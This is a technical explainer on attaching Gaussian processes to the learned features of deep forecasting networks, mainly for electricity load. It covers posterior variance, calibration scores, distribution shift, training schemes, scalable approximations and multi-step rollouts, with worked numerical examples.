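# Gaussian process uncertainty over the learned features of deep forecasting models

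## Gaussian processes, learned features and calibrated forecasts

A deep forecasting model is a neural network with many layers that predicts future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand or road traffic, from recent observations. Many such networks output one number for each future moment, with no margin of error. A Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, can supply one. In the combined model, the network condenses the observations into a short vector of features, and a GP on those features produces the forecast and its variance. The variance is small when the new features are close to those of past cases and grows as they move away. People who act on forecasts want this behavior, with wide intervals on days when the forecast deserves little trust. Achieving it is complicated because training determines which situations end up close together, and because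 the relation between past and future can itself change.

### From a week of readings to tomorrow's load

Grid operators decide today which power stations to run tomorrow, so they need a forecast of tomorrow's demand, or load. Debnath and Mia (2026) use a typical setup in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*. Their input covers the last 168 hours (one week), with twelve numbers for each hour: the load, four weather readings, six calendar values (hour, weekday, holiday and so on) and the share of demand met by renewable sources. The input therefore has 2,016 numbers, and their shortest forecast gives the load for each of the next 24 hours. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) describes a slightly different setup, in which the forecast goes out once a day at midnight and has 48 half-hourly steps.

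The network turns the window into a forecast through a series of layers. Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last hidden layer might output 64 numbers, which form the feature vector. An output layer then turns the feature vector into 24 loads, usually by taking weighted sums again. Training adjusts all the weights together until the forecasts come close to the recorded loads.

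The 64 features are learned, so nobody chooses what they represent. One might track how steeply demand rises in the morning, and another how much of the load follows the temperature. Each window becomes a point in a 64-dimensional latent space, and the GP depends on the geometry of these points. Two cold, dark weeks a year apart may lie very close together, while a week and the holiday week right after it may lie far apart.

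A GP can also use the raw inputs directly, without a network. Tan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes in Power Systems*, do this for a load series with 12,260 training cases and eight inputs, made up of past consumption and temperature. Distance is still a useful measure of similarity with eight well-chosen inputs, but with 2,016 it includes many differences that have no bearing on tomorrow's load. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, note that most popular GP kernels can adjust how much they smooth the data but cannot learn a representation of it. A deep kernel therefore measures distance between the network's features instead.

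### What a Gaussian process is

One example of a target is the load at 6 p.m. tomorrow, measured in standard deviations above or below its long-run average. An unknown function f maps feature vectors to this target. A Gaussian process describes the uncertainty about f by giving its values at any finite set of feature vectors a joint Gaussian distribution.

A mean function and a kernel determine that distribution. The mean function gives the expected value of f at each point before any data arrive. Modellers often set it to zero, which here means average load. The kernel gives the covariance between the values of f at any two points, so it controls how much an observation at one point affects the forecast at another.

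Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2026), in *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes*, illustrate Gaussian process prediction with four values of a signal. They know the signal at times 0, 1 and 2.5 and want to predict it at time 2. They assume that each value has variance 1 and that two values separated by a time gap have covariance exp(−gap²). The value at time 2 then has covariance 0.78 with the one at 2.5, 0.37 with the one at 1, and only 0.02 with the one at 0. Because the four values are jointly Gaussian, conditioning on the three known ones requires only linear algebra and gives another Gaussian. The best guess is a weighted sum of the known values, with weights of 0.74, 0.33 and −0.10 from nearest to farthest. Conditioning reduces the variance at time 2 from 1 to 0.30.

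GP regression does the same in feature space. The most common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the squared exponential:

k(z, z′) = s² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

Here z and z′ are two feature vectors and ‖z − z′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The signal variance s² is the variance of f at any point before any data are observed. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance decreases with distance.

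Suppose there are n training cases with feature vectors z₁, …, zₙ and recorded outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, and each outcome equals the function value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². With a zero mean function, the posterior mean and posterior variance of f at a new point z are

m(z) = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(z) = k(z, z) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

The column y holds the n outcomes. The column c holds the n kernel values between the new point and each training point, and K is the n-by-n table of kernel values among the training points. I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of K. The raised T turns a column into a row, and the raised −1 denotes the matrix inverse. For the RBF kernel, k(z, z) is s², so the variance formula starts from this prior variance and subtracts the variance explained by the training cases.

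### One training case

With a single training case the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers. Put that case at feature position 0, and let the signal variance be 1, the length scale 1 and the noise variance 0.1. For a new point at distance d, the column c is the single number exp(−d²/2), and K + σ²I is 1.1. So

v = 1 − exp(−d²)/1.1

The table gives the result at four distances and the posterior mean for a training outcome of 2, meaning a load two standard deviations above average.

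| Distance d | Posterior variance | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

At distance 0, the GP's prediction is nearly certain, limited only by the noise in its one observation. One length scale away, most of the reduction in variance is gone, and at two length scales practically all of it is. A GP's uncertainty is called "local" because each training case lowers the variance nearby and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere.

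The length scale sets the size of a neighbourhood. Increasing it from 1 to 3 lowers the variance at distance 2 from 0.98 to 0.42 without any new data. Modellers rarely know the right value in advance, so they usually choose the length scale and the two variances that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the training outcomes after averaging over functions.

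Two other features of the example recur in the evidence. First, however unusual the new point is, the posterior variance never exceeds the signal variance, and the forecast returns to the prior mean. Inputs at distances 3 and 300 both get a forecast of average load with the usual spread. Second, the training outcome y affects the mean but doesn't appear in the formula for the variance. If y had been −2 or any other value instead of 2, the variance column would be the same. Outcomes influence the variance only indirectly, through the choice of length scale, signal variance and noise variance, and in a deep kernel also through the training of the features.

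### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The posterior variance measures uncertainty about the function f. This uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A grid operator, however, has to plan for the load that actually occurs, which is f plus noise. The uncertainty from that noise is called aleatoric. It would remain even if f were known exactly, so more data of the same sort could not reduce it.

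For a GP with Gaussian noise the two simply add up:

variance of the outcome = v(z) + σ²

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) derives the general split of predictive variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts from the law of total variance. The aleatoric part is the noise variance averaged over the models that are plausible given the data, and the epistemic part is the variance of those models' mean predictions.

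The width of a forecast interval depends on the sum of the epistemic and noise variances. A central 90% interval for a Gaussian extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean. In the example, the total variance at distance 0 is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, so the interval is the mean plus or minus 0.72. At distance 2 the total variance is 1.08 and the interval is plus or minus 1.71, with nearly all of the width due to epistemic uncertainty. Near plentiful data, nearly all of the width is due to noise. With ten training cases at position 0 instead of one, the posterior variance there falls from 0.09 to 0.01, but the interval only narrows to plus or minus 0.55, and no number of further cases would bring it below 0.52. An operator therefore has to look at the two variances separately to tell whether a wide interval means that the day is unfamiliar or merely noisy.

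The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests, because what counts as irreducible depends on the model's inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring an additional input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If a steelworks switches on its furnaces at irregular hours, a load forecasting model must treat the jumps in demand as noise unless its inputs include the production schedule. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine-learning papers define each term in several conflicting ways.

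Haußmann and colleagues list four sources of epistemic uncertainty: chance variation in training, the limited size of the dataset, a model class that cannot represent the truth, and use of the model outside the domain of its training data. The posterior variance v(z) of a GP on learned features measures what remains unknown about f if the kernel and features are right, which is mostly uncertainty from limited data. It can also reflect use outside the training domain when unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. A second training run that produced different features would give different variances, and neither run's variance would include the disagreement between the two runs.

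### Coverage and calibration

A forecast is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches the observed error. The usual test for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If a model gives 90% intervals for twenty evening peaks and 18 of the actual peaks fall inside, coverage is 90%, as stated. If only 13 do, coverage is 65% and the intervals are too narrow. If all 20 do, the intervals may be too wide.

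Twenty cases are weak evidence about coverage. Even if a forecaster were perfectly calibrated and its errors independent, its 90% intervals would contain 16 or fewer of the 20 outcomes about 13% of the time. But real forecast errors are not independent. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the power draw of a computing cluster with 448 graphics processors, and its neural network's errors at consecutive steps had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.90. A thousand hourly forecasts with errors this correlated would carry much less information about coverage than a thousand independent ones.

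In the same benchmark, coverage fell far below the nominal level for LightGBM, which builds its predictions from many small decision trees and has no GP. Use of the cluster rose in mid-May 2021, partway through the training period, and stayed high through the test months. At the 24-hour horizon, LightGBM's nominal 90% intervals then contained only 63.4% of outcomes. Yao and colleagues raised coverage to 87.3% by shifting each predicted quantile according to the errors of the preceding 14 days.

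Coverage averaged over all cases can also hide poor coverage in some conditions. In the same 24-hour task, a naive forecaster that repeats the latest observed value reached 85.7% coverage overall but only 50.7% in the worst of four operating conditions. The average is therefore less informative for a method whose main advantage is meant to be *local* uncertainty. Testing whether its intervals widen in the right places requires coverage for subsets of cases, especially unfamiliar ones.

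Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster that issues the historical 5th and 95th percentiles every day will cover about 90% of outcomes if conditions don't change, but its forecasts won't distinguish one day from another. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set out the standard approach, which is to make the predictive distribution as sharp (concentrated) as possible, subject to calibration.

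### Scores for whole distributions

Two scores combine calibration and sharpness in one number, and both are lower for better forecasts. The negative log predictive density (NLPD) is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. For a Gaussian forecast with mean m and total variance V, and an outcome y, it equals

NLPD = ½ log(2πV) + (y − m)² / (2V)

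The first term penalises wide forecasts, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the stated variance.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares cumulative distributions. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The result is in the units of the forecast quantity, for example kilowatts. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value it reduces to the absolute error.

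Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, explain that forecasters trust these scores because both are proper. No forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, so exaggerating or understating uncertainty does not improve the score on average.

The two scores penalize errors quite differently. The table below shows both scores for three sizes of error, using the GP example's forecasts at distance 0 (total variance 0.19, "narrow") and distance 2 (total variance 1.08, "wide").

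| Error | NLPD, narrow | NLPD, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 1.42 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 10.57 | 2.81 | 1.75 | 1.43 |

The narrow forecast scores better on both measures when the error is small, but when the error is 2 it scores much worse on NLPD and only slightly worse on CRPS. This is because NLPD grows with the square of the error, while CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it. A few confident forecasts that are badly wrong can therefore dominate an average NLPD and barely change an average CRPS. The ranking of two models can depend on which score is reported, so it is worth checking which one was used.

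Yao and colleagues' results show the trade-off on recorded data. Their correction widened LightGBM's intervals where they were too narrow, and its CRPS fell from 1.746 to 1.551 kW. When they applied it to a convolutional network that already covered 87.6% of outcomes, coverage barely changed, but the average interval widened from 10.9 to 12.6 kW and the CRPS rose from 1.462 to 1.535 kW.

Another measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), comes from classification, where the model predicts a category with a stated confidence. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a model predicts whether tomorrow's peak will exceed a limit. It makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 at 60% confidence,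 of which 65% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the value depends on how one draws the bins. For intervals, the equivalent check is to compare stated and observed coverage at many levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, because a model can be right at one level and wrong at others.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate achievement

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the model was trained on. To test whether a variance can detect such inputs, experimenters compute it for both familiar and OOD cases and measure how well it separates the two groups. The standard measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case has a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three familiar cases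 have variances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 and two OOD cases have 0.30 and 0.60, the OOD case has the higher variance in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can be excellent even when the intervals built from the same variances are badly calibrated. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists invariance under strictly increasing transformations of the scores as a basic property of the measure. Suppose a GP's Gaussian forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and every total variance is then divided by 100. The ranking of cases and the ROC-AUC stay the same, but each interval shrinks to a tenth of its former width, and the nominal 90% intervals contain only about 13% of outcomes.

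A forecaster can also be calibrated without discriminating between cases. If it attaches the same interval to every case, it can have 90% coverage on average, but its ROC-AUC is 0.5 because a constant can't separate cases. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls calibration and discrimination "fully orthogonal", and gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every negative example a probability just under one half and every positive example a probability just over it. This classifier separates the two classes perfectly, but its probabilities are badly calibrated.

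Whether an application needs a correct ranking of forecasts by uncertainty or accurate interval widths depends on how people use the uncertainty estimate. A monitor that hands control to a human when the variance crosses a threshold mainly needs the ranking, plus a threshold set on suitable data. A grid operator who buys reserve capacity in proportion to the interval's width needs that width to be accurate.

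A GP's variance may rise in the right place but by the wrong amount. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional curve with four methods, including a GP, using training data from a limited range. Inside that range, all four had close to nominal coverage. Once the test included points outside it, coverage departed clearly from the stated levels for all four. The GP's variance outside the range depends on the kernel and its signal variance, and there were no training data there to check whether those were suitable. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that similar miscalibration should be expected when the features are learned too.

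### Two ways for conditions to change

Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two ways the conditions of use can differ from those of training. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input window x changes while the distribution of the outcome y given x stays the same. Under concept shift, the distribution of y given x changes while the distribution of x stays the same, so similar inputs now lead to different outcomes.

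The computing cluster in Yao and colleagues' benchmark is a plausible case of covariate shift. In mid-May the average number of processors in use rose from about 250 to about 350. About 61% of the training period came before the rise, and the whole test period came after it, so heavily loaded windows were a minority in the training data but typical in the test data. The convolutional network, whose input included the preceding 24 hours, kept its coverage close to nominal without any correction. This suggests that the relation between a day's history and the next day's load mostly held, although the benchmark did not test this directly.

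The COVID-19 lockdowns are the textbook example of concept shift in load forecasting. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compares four weekdays with similar weather but different load patterns. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that models built on calendar and weather information failed to capture the abrupt change in load. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that some forecast errors almost tripled between the weeks before lockdown and the weeks after it began. Concept shift can also be gradual. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) describes how rooftop solar panels in Alberta, Canada, slowly offset part of the growth in demand.

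If a GP load forecaster's only inputs are calendar and weather, the first Tuesday of lockdown has the same features as dozens of ordinary Tuesdays. The posterior variance is therefore close to its minimum and the interval is narrow, even though the forecast is badly off. If the input window also contains the past week's load, the first day still looks ordinary because the week before it was. Some days later, depressed readings fill the window, the features may move away from the training cases, and the variance can rise. By then the event is a mixture of both shifts, which Huang and colleagues regard as the common situation in practice. The delay matters because outcomes also arrive late. The error of a forecast made 24 hours ahead can't be measured until a day later, and until then only the inputs can show that something has changed.

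## How a Gaussian process is attached to a deep forecaster

Let g be the part of the forecaster that turns an input window x into features, and let k be a base kernel such as the RBF. The deep kernel, which gives the covariance between the function values for two windows x and x′, is then

k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′))

This is always a valid kernel, because the base kernel gives valid covariances for any set of points, including the points that g produces. Everything else in GP regression stays the same. For tomorrow's load at 6 p.m., the calculation has five steps:

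1. The network turns each of the n training windows into a feature vector, zᵢ = g(xᵢ).
2. The base kernel gives the n-by-n table K of covariances among these vectors.
3. A linear solver finds the n weights a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y. The first three steps happen only once, after training.
4. When a new window x arrives, the network computes z = g(x), and the base kernel gives the column c of covariances between z and the training vectors.
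5. The forecast mean is cᵀa, and the variance of the outcome is v(z) + σ².

If the new features lie one length scale away from the single training case in the earlier example, the mean is 1.10 and the total variance is 0.77, in standardised units. For a load that averages 3,000 MW with a standard deviation of 400 MW, this gives a forecast of 3,441 MW with a 90% interval of plus or minus 576 MW. For a 24-hour forecast, one can fit a separate GP for each hour on the same features.

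According to *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024), Salakhutdinov and Hinton were probably the first to train a Gaussian process (GP) on features learned by a neural network, in 2007. They pre-trained the network and then fine-tuned its weights by maximising the GP's marginal likelihood. In 2014, Calandra and colleagues combined a feedforward network with a GP under the name "manifold Gaussian process" and showed that it could learn sharp jumps. Both models could handle only a few thousand training cases.

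*Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method's current name and scaled it to two million cases. On 16 regression datasets, its deep kernels were at least as accurate as plain networks with the same architecture. On the largest, an electricity dataset, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.058 to 0.048. These comparisons measure the accuracy of the mean prediction. For uncertainty, the paper offers a plot of one step function with reasonable-looking intervals, which is very little evidence about calibration.

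### Three places for the GP

The most direct design replaces the network's output layer with a GP. *Learning Scalable Deep Kernels with Recurrent Structure* (Al-Shedivat, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) does this for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a window one time step at a time and updates an internal state at each step. The final state serves as the feature vector, so two windows count as similar if they leave the LSTM in similar states. The paper tests this model, called GP-LSTM, on two small industrial systems, a motor-driven belt and a hydraulic actuator, predicting the output from the inputs alone. Its error was 0.25 on the belt and 0.36 on the actuator, compared with 0.29 and 0.40 for a plain LSTM.

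A second design keeps the neural forecast and uses the GP for what is left over. Maddix, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Deep Factors with Gaussian Processes for Forecasting*, model many related series at once, such as the electricity use of many customers. An LSTM produces ten shared patterns, and each series has its own weights for combining them. A separate GP for each series then models its deviation from this combination:

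outcome = weighted sum of shared patterns + GP residual + noise

With only one week of hourly training data, the model beat DeepAR, a recurrent neural forecaster, and Prophet, a structural time-series model. Each model's predicted 90th percentile was scored with a loss that penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. For road traffic a day ahead, the model's loss was 0.090, against 0.149 for DeepAR and 0.191 for Prophet. These scores cover only one percentile, so they don't establish the coverage of whole prediction intervals.

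The two designs behave differently on days unlike the training data. A zero-mean GP output layer falls back on average load, while a residual GP falls back on the neural forecast, which may be much better or much worse. The variance also differs, because the kernel in Deep Factors compares the input covariates of each time step, not learned features. With calendar covariates alone, its variance would not respond to an event such as a lockdown. The neural part also adds no epistemic variance. A residual GP could use learned features instead of covariates, and its variance would then respond to the window's contents.

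The third design puts the GP inside a model that moves forward in time. Such a model has a latent state hₜ that summarises the system at time t, and a GP-distributed function f takes it to the next state:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, inputs) + noise

A second function turns each state into a forecast. In this design, uncertainty enters at every step and can accumulate, while the other two designs add it once, at the end. Training is difficult because the algorithm must infer the unobserved states together with f. Al-Shedivat and colleagues chose the simpler output layer partly for this reason. They also included results for a recurrent GP, which replaces a recurrent network's layers with GPs, in a test where each model's predictions were fed back as inputs. The recurrent GP had lower error than GP-LSTM on both systems, with 0.249 against 0.32 on the belt and 0.368 against 0.43 on the actuator. The recurrent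 GP's figures came from its own publication, so the runs may differ in other ways.

Later work on the output-layer design dealt largely with scale. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (2016) replaced the exact marginal likelihood with an approximation that suits large datasets and non-Gaussian outcomes. The design is now available as ready-made software. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to its library for neural simulation of physical systems, describes a GP "head" that replaces a network's last layer. The guide's main example is airflow around cars. For models with a latent state, Waxman and colleagues describe hybrids of GP dynamics and neural networks that are used for brain recordings and environmental monitoring.

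### Three ways to train

The simplest procedure is to train an ordinary forecaster, discard its output layer and freeze the rest. The features of the training windows are then fixed, so the modeller only has to fit the GP's length scale, signal variance and noise variance. This takes little compute and leaves the learned representation intact. However, the network learned its features by reducing forecast error, which doesn't require distances between features to reflect how similar the inputs are. If two kinds of day need the same forecast, the network can give them the same features, and a GP fitted afterwards cannot separate them.

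Joint training adjusts the network and the GP together by maximising the log marginal likelihood:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher when the outcomes agree with the covariances in K, and the second is higher when the training cases are strongly correlated. Since K depends on the features, the chain rule gives the derivative with respect to every network weight. Training can therefore move windows closer together or further apart in latent space. In one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to predict the rotation angle of photographed faces. Its two features captured the angle but not whose face it was. That helps the forecast, but the GP may then be as certain about a new person's face as about the faces in the training set. Joint training also adjusts thousands of parameters instead of three to maximise the marginal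 likelihood. This raises the question of overfitting, which Ober and colleagues examine.

The marginal likelihood also complicates training on small batches, which is how networks usually learn. Small batches work with squared error because it is a sum over cases, but the marginal likelihood is not such a sum, since K links every case to every other. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore held K fixed while they updated the network on batches, and recomputed it after each pass through the data. In their tests, this converged faster than using all the data at each step and gave lower errors for larger networks, though not for the smallest ones.

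Wilson and colleagues compromised by pre-training the network on squared error, fitting a GP to its top-level features, and then fine-tuning the network and GP together. The GP therefore starts from features that already predict well. NVIDIA's guide also recommends warming up the network before setting up the GP.

### The cost of an exact GP, and two ways to reduce it

With n training cases, an exact GP has to solve n equations in n unknowns. The usual method eliminates the unknowns one at a time, and each elimination updates up to n² entries of the matrix K, so the total work grows as n³. Al-Shedivat and colleagues' power-load dataset has 38,064 hourly steps. If each step is a training case, K has 1.45 billion entries and takes up 11.6 gigabytes in double precision, and solving the system once takes about 18 trillion operations. A fast processor could do that in seconds, but joint training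 changes the features, so it would have to repeat the calculation at every update.

Inducing points replace the training set with M representative locations in latent space, where M is much smaller than n. Let u be the function values at these locations. The method approximates the posterior of u by a Gaussian q(u) with covariance S, and the posterior variance at a new point z becomes

v(z) = k(z, z) − bᵀK_M⁻¹b + bᵀK_M⁻¹ S K_M⁻¹b

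Here b holds the kernel values between z and the inducing points, and K_M is the matrix of kernel values among the inducing points. The first two terms give the variance that would remain if u were known exactly. The last term adds the variance that comes from uncertainty about u.

Training maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, known as the variational bound or ELBO:

log p(y) ≥ Σᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | f(zᵢ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

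The sum measures how well the approximate posterior fits each training outcome. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q(u) is from the prior p(u). For a fixed kernel and fixed features, the two sides differ by the KL divergence between the approximate and true posteriors, so raising the bound improves the approximation. Because the bound is a sum over cases, the model can be trained on small batches. The number of operations grows as nM² instead of n³. With 1,024 inducing points, the power-load problem needs roughly 1,400 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors.

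The variance now depends on where the inducing points are. The table gives the posterior variance for the earlier example with one training case at position 0, under the exact GP and two approximations that each have a single inducing point. The full formula with an inducing point at 0 would reproduce the exact column.

| Position z | Exact GP | Inducing point at 2 | Inducing point at 0, first two terms omitted |
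|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

With the inducing point at 2, the model is nearly as uncertain at the training case as it was before seeing any data, and its variance is lowest at a point with no data. Good placement is therefore essential. NVIDIA warns that randomly placed inducing points are far from the features a trained network produces, and recommends choosing them from real features.

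The last column is more dangerous, because the variance falls to zero far from the data. The method writes f as a weighted combination of its values at the inducing points and leaves out the variance that remains once those values are known. *SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) starts from this form, but rescales each feature to a fixed range and covers that range with a dense, regular grid, so that every input has an inducing point nearby. Its kernel lets the model use only a few grid functions at a time, for example 12 per feature on a grid of 1,025 points. The dense grid keeps the omitted variance small, but if the rescaling squeezes unusual features into the region of ordinary ones, their variance will also be low.

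Optimising the bound can also distort the variance even when the inducing points are well placed. Waxman and colleagues note that purely variational methods often produce poorly calibrated posterior variances. NVIDIA describes how training can improve the bound by increasing the variance instead of improving the mean, and adds a squared-error term to the training objective to prevent this. In its guide, NVIDIA warns that the variance collapses or diverges without such precautions, and that even a well-trained head needs a calibration check on held-out cases.

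Wilson and colleagues handled two million cases with a related method, which interpolates the kernel between inducing points on a regular grid. The grid grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and they found the method most effective with five or fewer. Their networks for the 16 datasets therefore ended in two features. NVIDIA cautions that this kind of compression can discard the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar input.

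Random Fourier features take a different route. They approximate the kernel with F sine and cosine waves of random frequency across the latent space:

φ(z) = √(2/F) [sin(zᵀs₁), cos(zᵀs₁), …, sin(zᵀs_{F/2}), cos(zᵀs_{F/2})]

f(z) ≈ φ(z)ᵀθ, with each weight in θ drawn from a Gaussian of variance s²

For the RBF kernel, the frequency vectors s₁, s₂ and so on come from a Gaussian distribution. The model then becomes a linear regression with F weights, and its computation time grows as nF². SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) uses this approximation in its output layer and also limits how much each network layer can stretch its input.

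With no data, the variance is exactly s² everywhere, as it should be, but a large training set can make it too small far from the data. An RBF kernel fades to zero with distance, but the waves extend over the whole space, so every observation slightly reduces the variance at distant points too. If the data determine r independent combinations of the F weights precisely and leave the others at their prior, the average variance over distant points is s²(1 − r/F), whereas an exact GP would give s². With 1,024 waves and 512 combinations determined, this average is half what it should be. Using more waves reduces the problem but takes more computation.

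### Forecasting several steps ahead

A direct forecast has a separate output for each horizon, so the GP for 6 p.m. tomorrow predicts that hour's value directly from today's window. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, that the predictive distribution is exactly Gaussian because the input is known. However, distant horizons require more complicated functions and often longer inputs.

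Separate GPs also provide no correlations between hours, so an operator who needs an interval for the whole day's energy use has to assume them. If each hourly error has a standard deviation of 100 MW, the standard deviation of the 24-hour total's error is 490 MWh when the hourly errors are independent and 2,400 MWh when they are perfectly correlated. NVIDIA makes a similar point about the drag on a car, where adding up local variances as if they were independent makes the interval too narrow.

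A rollout uses a single model for the next hour and feeds each prediction back in as an input for the hour after. One model then serves every horizon, and it is easier to train. But after the first step, part of the input is itself uncertain. If p(z) is the distribution of the uncertain features, the next function value has the density

p(f) = ∫ N(f; m(z), v(z)) p(z) dz

where N(f; m, v) is the Gaussian density with mean m and variance v. Each possible z contributes a Gaussian with its own mean and width. Because m(z) and v(z) are curved functions, the mixture is generally not Gaussian and has no closed form. It may even have two peaks. The next step would need that irregular distribution as its input, and so on.

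The mean and variance of the mixture are easier to find than its shape. By the law of total variance,

variance of f = E[v(z)] + Var[m(z)]

In the one-case example with a training outcome of 2, let z be Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The first term is 0.62 and the second is 0.20, for a total of 0.82. Using only the mean input, z = 1, gives 0.67, which understates the uncertainty.

Scampicchio and colleagues review several approximations. Linearization replaces the curved functions with simple expansions around the mean input; here it gives 0.89, which is slightly too high. Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance, as above, and then treats the distribution as Gaussian. Sigma-point methods run a few carefully chosen inputs through the model. Sampling draws many possible futures and can represent a distribution of any shape, but it needs more computation. With a deep kernel,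 the exact formulas for moment matching no longer apply directly, because a nonlinear network turns Gaussian uncertainty about past loads into non-Gaussian uncertainty about features. Sampling still works because each simulated load can be added to the window, and the network computes new features from that window.

*MOrdReD* (Pérez Orozco, Abbati and Roberts, 2018) tested sampled rollouts on 45 time series. A GP predicted the next value from the last 100, drew a sample from that prediction and added it to the window, repeating this for 1,000 steps in each of 100 simulated futures. The GPs came closest to the paper's own neural method in accuracy but had the worst calibration of the methods compared. They used raw windows as inputs, so the result is more a warning about long rollouts than about learned features.

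One possible cause is that sampling each step separately treats the GP's errors as independent, but the same unknown function f applies at every step. If f is higher than the GP's mean for a certain kind of evening, it is higher on every such evening in the simulated future, and the errors add up instead of cancelling. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that ignoring these correlations can severely degrade the uncertainty estimate. A remedy they describe is to condition the GP on each sampled function value before drawing the next, so that every simulated future follows one consistent function. The computation grows with the length of the forecast because each new value adds a point to condition on.

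## Mathematical analysis: what the variance can and cannot register

All the designs above take their epistemic uncertainty from the same formula, or from an approximation to it:

v(z) = k(z, z) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

Algebra can identify some changes in conditions to which this variance cannot respond at all, but it can't determine how often failures occur on real data.

### New outcomes at familiar inputs

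The outcomes y don't appear in this formula, so pure concept shift doesn't change any posterior variance if the network and kernel settings are fixed.

The errors can still become large. In the one-case example at distance 0, the 90% interval is plus or minus 0.72 standard deviations of load. Suppose such intervals are calibrated until demand on such days drops by one standard deviation, or 400 MW. The intervals keep their width, but only about 26% of outcomes now fall inside them.

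Adding the new outcomes to the training set does not make the variance reflect contradictions between outcomes. Suppose a second case has the same position as the first, but its outcome is −2 instead of 2. The posterior mean moves from 1.82 to 0, which is reasonable. But the posterior variance falls from 0.09 to 0.05, exactly as it would if the two outcomes had agreed. The model can only attribute the contradiction to noise, and two noisy readings determine a function value more precisely than one.

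Refitting the kernel settings does make the variance depend on the outcomes. If the signal variance stays at 1, the noise variance that maximises the marginal likelihood of these two cases is 4.7 instead of 0.1, and the intervals become much wider. But the model has a single noise variance for all inputs, so the intervals widen on every kind of day, including days when nothing has changed. The extra width also counts as aleatoric uncertainty, even though more data from the new conditions would reduce the error.

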